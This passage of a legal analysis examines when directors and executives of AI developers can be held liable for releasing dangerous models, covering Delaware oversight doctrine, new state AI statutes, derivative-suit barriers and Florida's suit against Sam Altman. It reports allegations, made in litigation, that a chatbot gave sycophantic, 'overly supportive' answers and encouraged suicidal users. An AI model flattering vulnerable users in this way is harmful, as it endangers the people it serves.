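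In an October 2026 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Robert Rhee lists corporate waste as a separate form of bad faith. Waste is an exchange so one-sided that no businessperson of sound judgment could think the company got enough in return. A release that risked the company's destruction for a trivial gain would in theory qualify, but the gain from releasing a leading model is rarely trivial.

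### The case for a wider duty

Claire Hill, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks courts have set the limit of directors' oversight duty in the wrong place. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Should Caremark Encompass?*, which summarizes an article with Zohreh Zakiani, Hill points out that the most successful oversight claims involved vivid harm to outsiders, such as the Boeing crashes and Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream. The damage to those companies' reputations and finances was arguably at least as serious as their legal trouble. Hill infers that the duty could be based on the risk of harm to third parties that would badly damage the company. On that view, directors should have to monitor such a risk even if no one is breaking the law.

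A dangerous AI model fits this description well. Injured people would sue the developer, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt it. The sums can be enormous even for conduct that looked like ordinary product design at the time. *Meta's $16.68 billion child safety settlement is a D&O and tech benchmark* (Urosevic, 2026) describes a settlement with 29 states, reached mid-trial, when the company's theoretical exposure was $1.4 trillion. ("D&O" is insurers' shorthand for directors and officers.) The settlement shows how expensive harm from a product can be, but because the states relied on consumer-protection and privacy statutes, it doesn't show that the prospect of ordinary injury suits triggers an oversight duty.

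The argument from tort liability would mean that the directors of almost any manufacturer are acting in bad faith, because it treats foreseeing lawsuits as knowing of a legal violation. Every carmaker's board knows that some people will die in its cars and that some families will win lawsuits. But tort law mostly makes a company pay for the harm it causes, and directors can treat that cost as a business risk.

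A court ruling may change the position. If a jury has found that a design wrongfully injured users, and the directors knowingly keep selling it, they can no longer say that its legality was uncertain. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) illustrates this "outside in" effect with a recent verdict. After a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming a user through addictive design, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what their boards would do with that fact. A board that changed the design, or appealed with reasonable arguments, would have a good answer. Relying on such a verdict is the most promising way to bring tort liability within the oversight duty, though no Delaware decision about AI has adopted this approach.

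*Citigroup* is evidence against the argument from ruinous loss, because the directors won even though the bank needed a government rescue. In *Marchand*, Strine did give weight to the fact that Blue Bell's survival depended on food safety, but the company was also subject to binding food-safety rules.

Even if Delaware accepted Hill's view in full, it would do little to make the directors in the hospital example liable. Hill stresses that oversight law concerns process and that a good process precludes liability. A board would breach the wider duty if it never asked about a catastrophic but lawful risk, but not if it asked, understood the answer and accepted the risk. Hill also expects the wider duty to work mostly by shaping what directors regard as proper conduct, through judges' criticism and professional norms, with only a modest effect on who pays.

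In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Boston University law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI changes how directors prove their good faith, but not what counts as bad faith. The post is mainly about companies that use AI to detect fraud and other violations. If the software never produced a warning, directors cannot have consciously ignored it. They can still act in bad faith by consciously ignoring signs that the software is failing, such as a sudden drop in alerts while outside complaints are rising. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that relies on automated monitors to catch misuse of its models.

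In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) doubts that the doctrine has as much force as lawyers tend to suppose. The paper analyzes all the Delaware decisions on oversight claims since 1996 and finds the requirement to monitor "more rhetoric than reality". The requirement has changed how boards behave, but courts rarely impose liability for breaching it. If Shiman is right, a plaintiff who needs a judge to extend the doctrine to lawful risks starts from a very weak position.

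Petrin's view falls between these two. He sees signs of tightening in *Marchand* and thinks that AI cases, as they develop, could make directors' duties more specific. He also points out that the harder an AI harm is to foresee, the harder it is to show that a manager breached a duty by not preventing it. In the long run, he expects the law to hold companies directly responsible and give much less weight to managers' personal fault.

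Matera's reading fits the decisions best. Hill better explains why *Marchand* and *Boeing* seemed so serious, but in *Marchner* (2026) the Court of Chancery still required a violation of law.

### What now counts as positive law

States have begun to regulate large AI developers, which makes it harder to argue that almost no law governs the release of a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the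 law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

These laws bind the company rather than its directors, but an oversight claim requires only that the company be bound. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, which turns some of the company's own promises into legal duties. Suppose the directors of the developer in the earlier example, whose policy requires safeguards that outside testers cannot break, approve a release knowing that the testers broke them. Under the statute, they have knowingly caused the company to break the law, as the stockholders alleged in *Massey*, and not merely departed from company policy.

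The small fines do not limit such a claim. Stockholders would ask for the company's whole loss from the unlawful release, including settlements and lost customers. They would have to show that the violation caused the loss, which would be much easier for a forbidden release than for a late incident report. If the company reported a disaster five days late, it might be fined for the delay, but the delay would not have caused the disaster.

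Yet none of the three laws simply forbids releasing a dangerous model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped that ban and brought the law close to California's. SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power can fall outside the definition.

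Each company writes its own framework, so it has some control over how easily it can break the law. A future plaintiff could much more easily prove a breach of a firm commitment not to release a model that fails a named test than of a statement that management will weigh the results and take appropriate measures. Statutes meant to make safety promises binding may therefore encourage companies to promise less, unless regulators insist on specific commitments.

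The directors must also know about the violation. Boeing operates under detailed safety rules, but in August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims over the January 2024 door plug blowout on one of its jets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) notes that Boeing's board had created an aerospace safety committee after the earlier 737 MAX crashes, and that the ruling depended on good faith. Honest disagreement about what the law requires can also protect directors. Hill cites a case in which a company disputed a finding that it had acted illegally, and its directors were not held liable. An AI developer might argue in good faith that SB 53 did not cover a model or that a provision was unconstitutional.

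Older consumer-protection and securities statutes also matter because they forbid companies to mislead customers and investors. A company can violate them during an otherwise lawful release by saying that the model passed a safety test it failed. Directors who know the test result may face more legal risk from that false statement than from the release itself.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised the federal government that they would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These promises are part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

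Breaking the accord therefore does not violate positive law. Similarly, directors may be unwise to ignore the SEC guidance in *SolarWinds*, but ignoring it does not establish bad faith.

The auditors' reports could matter more than the accord itself. If an auditor tells the board that the company is violating its SB 53 framework or hiding incidents from a regulator, the directors have received a red flag and must respond. If the auditor says only that the model is more dangerous than management believes, *Marchner* suggests that the report describes a business risk. The first report would help a stockholder's lawsuit more, even though the second might be more alarming. The company could also be misleading investors if it publicly claims to meet the accord's standards while its directors know it doesn't.

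### Does public benefit status change the answer?

Anthropic and the OpenAI company that releases models are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director of such a company might seem to have a legal duty not to endanger the public.

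Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. People whom a model might injure are among those affected. A board that considered only revenue would not meet this requirement.

But the section gives directors considerable protection. It creates no duty to the affected people. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' fiduciary duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter says otherwise, failing to strike the balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation if the director has no conflict of interest. The directors in the hospital example would probably be safe if they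 had weighed the patients' interests before voting.

Public benefit status mainly gives a cautious board more freedom. Directors who delay a profitable model to protect the public can defend the delay as part of their job, without showing that it will benefit stockholders. The statute rarely requires them to delay, however. Its protections refer to directors, so an officer who was grossly negligent in preparing a release could not rely on their wording.

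OpenAI's charter may impose a stricter duty. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. If a director knowingly approved an unsafe release for the revenue, a stockholder could argue that this was a deliberate breach of a known duty, which is bad faith even if no statute prohibits the release. The director would reply that the mission requires OpenAI to make powerful models available to the public and to earn enough to keep building them. A court would then have to decide whether the director acted for the mission or for the revenue, and board minutes seldom record directors' motives.

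## Who can sue the directors, and what stands in the way?

Only the company, or a stockholder acting on its behalf in a derivative suit, can sue directors for breaching their duties to it. Companies seldom do, because the directors decide which lawsuits the company brings, so it is usually left to a stockholder. The stockholder has to clear several procedural barriers before a court hears evidence about why the company released a model, and most cases end at one of them.

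### Owning shares at the right time

In Delaware, the plaintiff must have owned shares when the alleged wrong took place and must keep them until the case ends. One share is enough, because Section 327 of the corporate code sets no minimum holding for an ordinary corporation, as Open Casebook notes.

The timing of share ownership excludes more people than the number of shares does. An investor who buys stock after reading about a disaster cannot sue over the decision that caused it. The Massey stockholders had bought their shares early enough, but they lost the right to sue when another company bought Massey.

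Anthropic, for example, expected its shares to begin trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Members of the public who bought shares then cannot bring a derivative suit over a model that Anthropic released before that date. Employees, founders and earlier investors can if they held shares when the model was released.

### Getting the company's records

A derivative complaint must contain specific facts, but courts generally don't allow discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence) until the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Stockholders therefore usually begin with section 220 of the corporate code, which lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose. Investigating wrongdoing counts as a proper purpose if the stockholder has some credible basis for suspecting it.

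The company may refuse a stockholder's demand to inspect its records, and the stockholder then has to bring a separate lawsuit to see them. One Alphabet stockholder did so in June 2025, according to Mealey's *Stockholder Of Google Parent Sues Over Denial Of Demand To Inspect Records* (2025). He wanted documents about his allegation that Google was breaking federal law by keeping TikTok in its app store.

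Until 2025, Delaware courts could order a company to hand over emails if its formal records lacked information a stockholder needed. SB 21, a Delaware statute signed in March 2025, made emails much harder to get. Stockholders can now normally get only the records on a fixed list, which includes the charter, board minutes, materials given to the board or its committees, and directors' independence questionnaires. To get anything else, a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is necessary. If the company kept no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

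Suppose an AI company's safety researchers warn the chief executive in chat messages that a new model is unusually good at hacking, and the chief executive tells nobody. The board's papers will not mention the warning. A stockholder who inspects them could argue that the board had no system for learning of such dangers, much as Blue Bell's stockholder did based on gaps in that company's minutes. But the stockholder probably couldn't get the messages, which are the best evidence against the chief executive. SB 21 therefore protects officers more than directors in a case like this, even though officers are in theory easier to hold liable.

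The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, but the case did not concern the law's limits on inspection. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21* explains that the court considered whether the law's protections for deals involving a conflict of interest unconstitutionally took power away from the Court of Chancery, and whether the law could eliminate claims that had already arisen. The court found no constitutional violation on either question. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) specifies that the ruling covers sections 1 and 3 of the law. The inspection limits are in section 2 and remain in force.

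Delaware passed the law partly to stop companies from moving to other states. Bell, Kristy and colleagues, in *Open for Business*, count the ruling among several recent steps by Delaware's courts and legislature to protect the state's reputation with business.

### Showing that the board cannot decide for itself

A stockholder who has enough facts must still either demand that the board bring the case or explain why the board should not decide whether to sue. A stockholder who makes the demand concedes that the directors are fit to decide, and a court will then apply the business judgment rule to their refusal. So most plaintiffs skip the demand and argue that it would have been futile.

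The current test comes from *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a suit over Facebook's abandoned plan to issue nonvoting shares. The Delaware Supreme Court told judges to ask three questions about each director:

- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
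- Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half the board, the stockholder can sue without first making a demand on the board. The plaintiff in the Facebook case lost. The company had an exculpation clause, so a claim of carelessness did not put the directors at substantial risk of liability.

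In an oversight case, the second question usually matters most, since outside directors rarely profit personally from a release. The stockholder has to allege specific facts suggesting that at least half the board acted in bad faith. A federal court in Delaware applied this standard in 2026 to a suit against the directors of Equinix, which operates data centers. According to *We secured dismissal of a putative derivative action*, an account by the winning law firm, Davis Polk, the judge found no allegation that audit committee members had seen and ignored red flags. The strong performance figures they discussed at meetings did not count as warnings.

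The test also protects officers whose boards behaved well. Suppose a chief executive misleads an independent and conscientious board, then releases a model through gross negligence. The company may have a good claim against the chief executive, but a stockholder cannot bring it, because the directors are fit to decide whether to sue. They may prefer to fire the chief executive quietly or do nothing.

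SB 21 may make the third question harder for plaintiffs too. If the board of a listed company has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, the law presumes that the director has no stake in a deal to which he or she is not a party. Only substantial and specific facts can overcome the presumption. The provision mainly concerns conflicted transactions, but defendants will probably ask courts to apply the same reasoning to demand futility.

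### The Meta trial

A case that survives the motion to dismiss can still end before trial. The board may appoint a special litigation committee of directors who have no stake in the dispute, and the committee may investigate and then ask the court to dismiss the case. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), the committee must prove that it was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably, and the judge can refuse to dismiss the case even if it does.

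A committee's independence can be a problem in the technology industry. In a 2003 case about alleged insider trading at Oracle, Strine refused to end the suit because both committee members were Stanford professors and several defendants had close ties to Stanford, including large donations. The leaders of AI companies often share investors, universities and former employers, so a committee at one of these companies might face the same objection.

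The Meta privacy suit is the best example of a case that overcame these obstacles. In 2018, news reports revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook, as Meta was then called, was already under a 2012 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order to protect users' privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. Stockholders sued Mark Zuckerberg, former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and other current and former directors. They alleged that the defendants had knowingly let the company violate the order, and that the board had overpaid the FTC to spare Zuckerberg from personal liability. They also accused Zuckerberg of selling shares on inside information. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

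The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the main claims in 2023. When the trial began on July 16, 2025, the stockholders were seeking $8 billion for the company. According to a post by Shiman on CLS Blue Sky Blog, it was perhaps the first trial in Delaware's history of an oversight claim involving a public company's director.

The parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. They later disclosed the amount, $190 million, about 2% of what the stockholders had sought. The case had lasted seven years, and no judge decided whether the directors had breached their duties. Unlike a suit over a lawful release, the case involved a binding government order that applied directly to the company's conduct.

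Settlements like this need a judge's approval, and their stated value can mislead. Alphabet's 2025 settlement of the derivative suit over antitrust violations was valued at $500 million over ten years, all of it Alphabet's own spending on compliance. The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (2025) ranked it among the largest ever. In her *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the $500 million was Alphabet's total promised spending, not an increase, and asked how much it had been planning to spend anyway. She approved the settlement that September but gave the stockholders' lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they wanted, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*.

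### Texas and the 3% rule

Texas lets companies block most derivative suits at the outset. Senate Bill 29, a 2025 statute, allows a listed company to set a minimum shareholding for plaintiffs, as high as 3% of its outstanding shares. According to The Texas Lawbook, the statute also narrowed inspection rights and raised the standard for pleading a claim.

SpaceX, a Texas corporation, has adopted the full 3% threshold. It acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026, so the rule now covers the developer of the Grok models. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* put the cost of a 3% stake at about $37 billion, based on a valuation of $1.25 trillion. SpaceX went public in June at about $1.77 trillion, which raised the figure to roughly $53 billion. Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* concludes that such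 thresholds effectively eliminate derivative litigation. Deminor funds lawsuits and so has an interest in the question, but its conclusion is hard to dispute, because hardly anyone outside the company owns that much stock and the fund managers who might come close very rarely sue.

A plaintiff who owned enough stock to sue would still have to prove more than in Delaware. At listed companies, Texas law protects directors and officers unless the plaintiff proves fraud, intentional misconduct, an act outside the company's legal powers or a knowing violation of law. A SpaceX officer who released a dangerous model through gross negligence alone would therefore not be liable, though an officer of a Delaware company could be.

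### Where the main AI companies stand

| Company | Incorporated in | Listed? | Who controls it | Shares needed for an ordinary derivative suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Delaware | Yes | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about 53% of the votes | One |
| Meta | Delaware | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | One |
| OpenAI Group | Delaware | No | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | One |
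| Anthropic | Delaware | Yes, since November 2026 | A trust that elects most directors, and the founders, who hold 50.1% of the general vote | One |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Texas | Yes, since June 2026 | Elon Musk, with about 85% of the votes | 3%, worth about $53 billion at the offering price |

Alphabet and Meta stockholders can sue despite founder control. That control weakens other remedies, since outside stockholders cannot vote the directors out. It may also help a plaintiff show that some directors depend on the founder, although Delaware courts require more evidence than the fact that the founder elected them.

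At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A single share held by the founders' own company carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public stockholders share the other votes and generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to a passage from the filing quoted in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

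This structure is meant to keep the company responsible, but it could also block derivative suits. Because the trust elects more than half the directors, a stockholder cannot show that a demand would be futile without discrediting at least one of the trust's choices, and directors chosen by financially disinterested trustees look independent of the founders. A plaintiff might answer that the trust is weaker than it seems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them. The plaintiff would still need facts about a particular director.

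### Suing over the public benefit

Stockholders of Anthropic and OpenAI Group must meet an additional ownership threshold if they claim that the directors failed to do the balancing that public benefit status requires. Section 367 of the Delaware Code requires the plaintiffs to together own at least 2% of the company's shares. For a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%, according to FindLaw's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*.

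Going public therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue on this ground. At the offering price of $83, 2% of the company's roughly 17 billion shares would cost about $28 billion. The $2 million alternative requires about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund or a few early employees could easily own. The timing rule still applies, so new investors can sue this way only over decisions made after they bought their shares.

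OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the full 2% applies. Even at the company's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, a 2% stake was worth $10 billion. The foundation and Microsoft each held more than a quarter of the company after its restructuring that month. Neither is likely to sue, because the foundation appoints the directors and Microsoft's business depends on OpenAI's success. Employees could combine their holdings, but they would be suing the people who run their employer.

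Section 367 covers only claims about balancing, so a stockholder with a single share can still bring an ordinary oversight claim against either company's directors. Defendants may argue that a complaint relying on the company's safety mission is really a balancing claim, and courts would have to decide how to distinguish the two.

A plaintiff who meets the threshold would also struggle to prove the case. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that Anthropic's governance gives it wide leeway in measuring whether it is benefiting society. That leeway makes it difficult to show that the directors failed to balance competing interests.

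Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, tried to enforce its mission by a different route. He sued the organization and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly betraying its charitable purpose by adding a for-profit arm. OpenAI responded that he had known of the plans and agreed to them, and that a nonprofit board still controlled the company. After a three-week trial, the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed the case on May 18, 2026, according to Bennett and Holmes, in *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Musk promised to appeal. The jury decided only whether he had sued in time, so the outcome is little evidence of whether OpenAI kept to its mission.

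### The suit over Alphabet's training data

*Operational AI Washing*, written by Akerman lawyers and published in Law360 in June 2026, reported that there was still no final Delaware decision on an AI oversight claim. None appears to have followed by early December. But stockholders have started to bring such claims, most prominently against Alphabet's leaders.

Phil Rosen, an Alphabet stockholder, filed the suit on November 11, 2026, in federal court in San Jose, California. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 13 defendants as ten directors, including Page, Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai, and three other senior officers. The complaint alleges that they adopted an unlawful business strategy of training AI on copyrighted works and voice recordings without permission, and that they misled stockholders in proxy statements,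 the documents companies send out before a vote. Rosen wants damages for Alphabet, the return of executive pay, and better board oversight of compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law. No court has tested the allegations, and Alphabet had not responded by the end of November.

Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* summarizes the theory as ignored warnings that led to a "tidal wave of litigation". The warnings were mostly earlier lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) mentions copyright suits against Google from 2023 onward and a $100 million settlement over biometric data. The complaint names datasets that Google allegedly used, including books from the pirate site Z-Library. It also claims that the company took voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech without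 the written consent that Illinois law requires.

Rosen has one clear advantage over the SolarWinds stockholders, because copyright law and the Illinois statute are both binding. But he must show that the directors knew the company was breaking these laws. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training models on copyrighted books was fair use on the facts before them, so Alphabet's directors can say they honestly thought the practice was legal. The allegation about pirated copies is harder to answer this way, because one of the judges also held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated books.

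Demand futility is likely to be the first serious test. Rosen has to disqualify at least five of Alphabet's ten directors. He emphasizes the three on the audit committee, who he alleges have heightened responsibilities for risk. The Equinix ruling suggests that their committee role will not be enough unless he can show what warnings they received. According to Bot Mutiny, Rosen expects discovery to produce substantial further evidence, but he will probably have to survive a motion to dismiss before discovery begins.

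His theory of loss also has a weakness. He argues in the complaint that Alphabet overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion on its own shares between April 2023 and November 2025, because investors did not know about the legal risk. Alphabet paid about $148 a share on average, and by the end of the period the stock was trading at around twice that price, so it will be difficult to persuade a court that the company overpaid. If Alphabet ends up settling with authors, musicians and speakers, the cost of those settlements would be a more convincing measure of loss.

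The case is one of several. Stockholders have sued Adobe's board over copyrighted training data, and Rosen and the same law firm filed a *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) against Apple's leaders in August over a dataset of about 196,640 pirated books. All three suits challenge how a company trained its models rather than its decision to release them, probably because so few laws restrict a release. Even if Rosen wins, Delaware's judges would not have to follow a California federal court's reading of Delaware law.

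### Why the damages can be far smaller than the harm

A derivative suit recovers only the company's own losses, so harm to other people counts only to the extent that the company pays for it. Any money recovered goes to the company, not to the people harmed. Suppose an attacker uses a model to shut down hospitals and causes $5 billion of harm to patients and their families. If the developer has to pay them $1 billion and loses customers worth another $500 million, the stockholders can seek at most $1.5 billion from the directors. If courts decide that only the attacker is responsible, the developer owes the patients and families nothing, and the claim against the directors shrinks to $500 million.

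When a company goes bankrupt, its claims against directors and officers usually become part of the property that a trustee collects for creditors, including people with injury claims against the company. The airline's bankruptcy trustee, not its stockholders, brought the Tower Air suit. If a disaster bankrupted an AI developer, the victims might therefore receive some of the money recovered from its directors and officers, though secured lenders would ordinarily have first claim on the assets pledged to them.

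## When can injured people and states sue an executive directly?

Injured people and states can sue an executive directly if that person directed, authorized or carried out the wrong. The title of chief executive is not enough. Unlike stockholders in a derivative suit, these plaintiffs don't need to own shares or get the board's permission. Several of them have sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but no court appears to have decided yet whether he is personally liable for harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused.

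### What counts as taking part

Under the personal participation rule, an officer who takes part in a wrong is liable alongside the company. The plaintiff can collect from either, but not twice for the same loss.

It is hard to decide what an executive must have done to be personally liable. Suppose a safety team tests a model and recommends releasing it, and the chief executive approves. If the model turns out to have a hidden defect, the chief executive authorized the release but did nothing careless. If the testers had instead asked for another month and the chief executive had refused, the refusal itself might be careless. Complaints against AI executives therefore tend to focus on times when a leader allegedly overruled the safety staff.

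In a 2025 trademark ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let an infringement claim against OpenAI continue but dismissed the claims against Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Courthouse News' *Trademark infringement case against OpenAI can proceed*. The claims came from Open Artificial Intelligence, a firm founded by Guy Ravine, which OpenAI had sued over its name. Ravine alleged that Altman had met him in 2015 and asked him to change his business's name, and had asked in 2022 about buying his web domain. Rogers held that Altman's general influence did not show "affirmative participation in the alleged infringement". She also refused to credit statements made "on information and belief", which the plaintiff believes but does not know firsthand, when no further facts supported them.

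Rogers had reached a similar result in November 2024, in lawsuits over social media's effects on children. The plaintiffs called Mark Zuckerberg the guiding spirit behind Meta's alleged concealment of the risks. Rogers dismissed the claims against him because they lacked specifics about what he had done, and control over a company's activities was not enough by itself. Meta remained a defendant.

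### The California test

Most of the private suits against Altman are in California, where the leading case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). After a burglary, Frances T. installed extra outdoor lights at the condominium she owned in Los Angeles, but the directors of the owners' association ordered her to remove them. Complying left the outside of her home dark because of the wiring, and that night an intruder raped and robbed her. She sued the association and its directors.

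The California Supreme Court allowed her negligence claim against the directors to proceed. Under its test, a plaintiff can satisfy the first requirement in either of two ways:

- The director specifically authorized, directed or took part in the wrongful conduct.
- The director knew or should have known that a hazard under the board's control could injure the plaintiff, and negligently failed to act.

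The plaintiff must also show that an ordinarily prudent person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently. A director who reasonably relied on expert advice may therefore escape liability even if the company does not.

The court rejected two defenses that work well against stockholders. The directors owed duties to the association, but they also had the same duty as anyone else not to create an unreasonable risk of injury to others. The business judgment rule did not protect them, because it governs directors' obligations to the company and its members, not their responsibility for physically injuring someone.

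Under this test, an AI executive's greater risk is probably liability for ignoring a hazard. A chief executive who reasonably approved a release could still be negligent for leaving the model unchanged after learning that it was encouraging suicidal users.

### Control and knowledge in consumer-protection cases

States mostly sue under statutes against deceptive and unfair business practices, which can make executives liable even if they did not personally deceive anyone. The usual test comes from federal cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission. A court can order an individual to stop if that person took part in the deception or had authority to control it. To make the person pay, the government must also prove that they knew of the deception, were recklessly indifferent to the truth, or deliberately avoided learning it.

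Even a modest role may be enough to make an executive personally liable. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, claimed in advertisements that its products could treat or prevent heart disease and other conditions. Its president, Matthew Tupper, argued that he should not be personally liable because the owners had the final say. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015 because Tupper had attended meetings about the advertising, edited the copy and managed the marketing team.

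Florida's statute requires its courts to give great weight to federal interpretations of this kind, but Florida courts have often described the test for individual liability as direct participation. The difference could matter to a chief executive who supervised a misleading campaign without writing any of it.

### Florida's complaint against Altman

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". The office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the suit as the first such case by a state.

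Four of the complaint's ten counts rely on the state's consumer-protection statute. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Altman is a defendant on every count except fraudulent misrepresentation, which concerns OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The complaint attributes those assurances to the company, not to him.

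The complaint's main allegations about Altman are unproven. Each supports something the state would have to prove, though the complaint does not set out a separate test for his liability.

| Allegation | What it is meant to prove | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production | Participation and control | The complaint gives no example of a harmful feature he chose |
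| He overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o | Participation in a careless release; gross negligence | It does not identify the staff or describe what they told him |
| He promoted GPT-5 as a team of Ph.D.-level experts | Participation in deceptive marketing | This was sales talk, not a factual promise |
| He said publicly that AI could destroy humanity | Knowledge of danger | Extinction is not the danger that hurt these users |
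| He told the board in 2022 that a safety panel had approved GPT-4 features, some of which it had not | Knowledge that reviews were incomplete | The features belonged to a different model |
| He directed ChatGPT's design and deployment "as used in Florida" | The court's jurisdiction over him | He made decisions in California for users everywhere |

The allegation about GPT-4o is the most important. According to the complaint, OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a competing Google release and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. Florida also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time. If Florida can prove this, it will have shown that a named executive made a specific decision against expert advice, which would count as participation under almost any version of the test.

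The evidence in the complaint is stronger against OpenAI than against Altman. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and the complaint says the team responsible for evaluating catastrophic risks admitted that the testing had been "squeezed". Neither remark identifies who made the decision. Florida makes most of its factual allegations on information and belief. Rogers made that one of her objections to Ravine's claims, but Florida offers much more detail than Ravine did. Her ruling doesn't bind Florida's courts, but they also require a complaint to state the essential facts.

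Florida also has to connect the shortened tests to an injury. It names five people who used GPT-4o, including Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission concerned an update released about two weeks after Raine's death and nearly a year after the model's launch, so it does not show that longer testing before the launch would have caught the problem. The connection is even weaker for the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, because Florida's complaint does not identify the model the gunman used.

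About thirty paragraphs describe Altman's career, from his first startup to the OpenAI board's decision to fire him in 2023, and allege a pattern of deception. In May 2026, Altman testified at the trial of Elon Musk's suit that he was an honest and trustworthy businessman. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a person's character to prove how that person acted on a particular occasion, so a jury might never hear much of this material.

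The consumer-protection counts may be easier to win. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and the statute defines "willful" to include conduct that the defendant should have known was unfair or deceptive. The state therefore might not have to prove that Altman knew the conduct was wrong, though it would still have to link him to it. One million violations at the maximum penalty would total $10 billion, but a court might count violations differently or impose much less.

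The reported rulings so far have concerned procedure. OpenAI fought to keep the case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the state requested an injunction that would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

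### Texas and the other government suits

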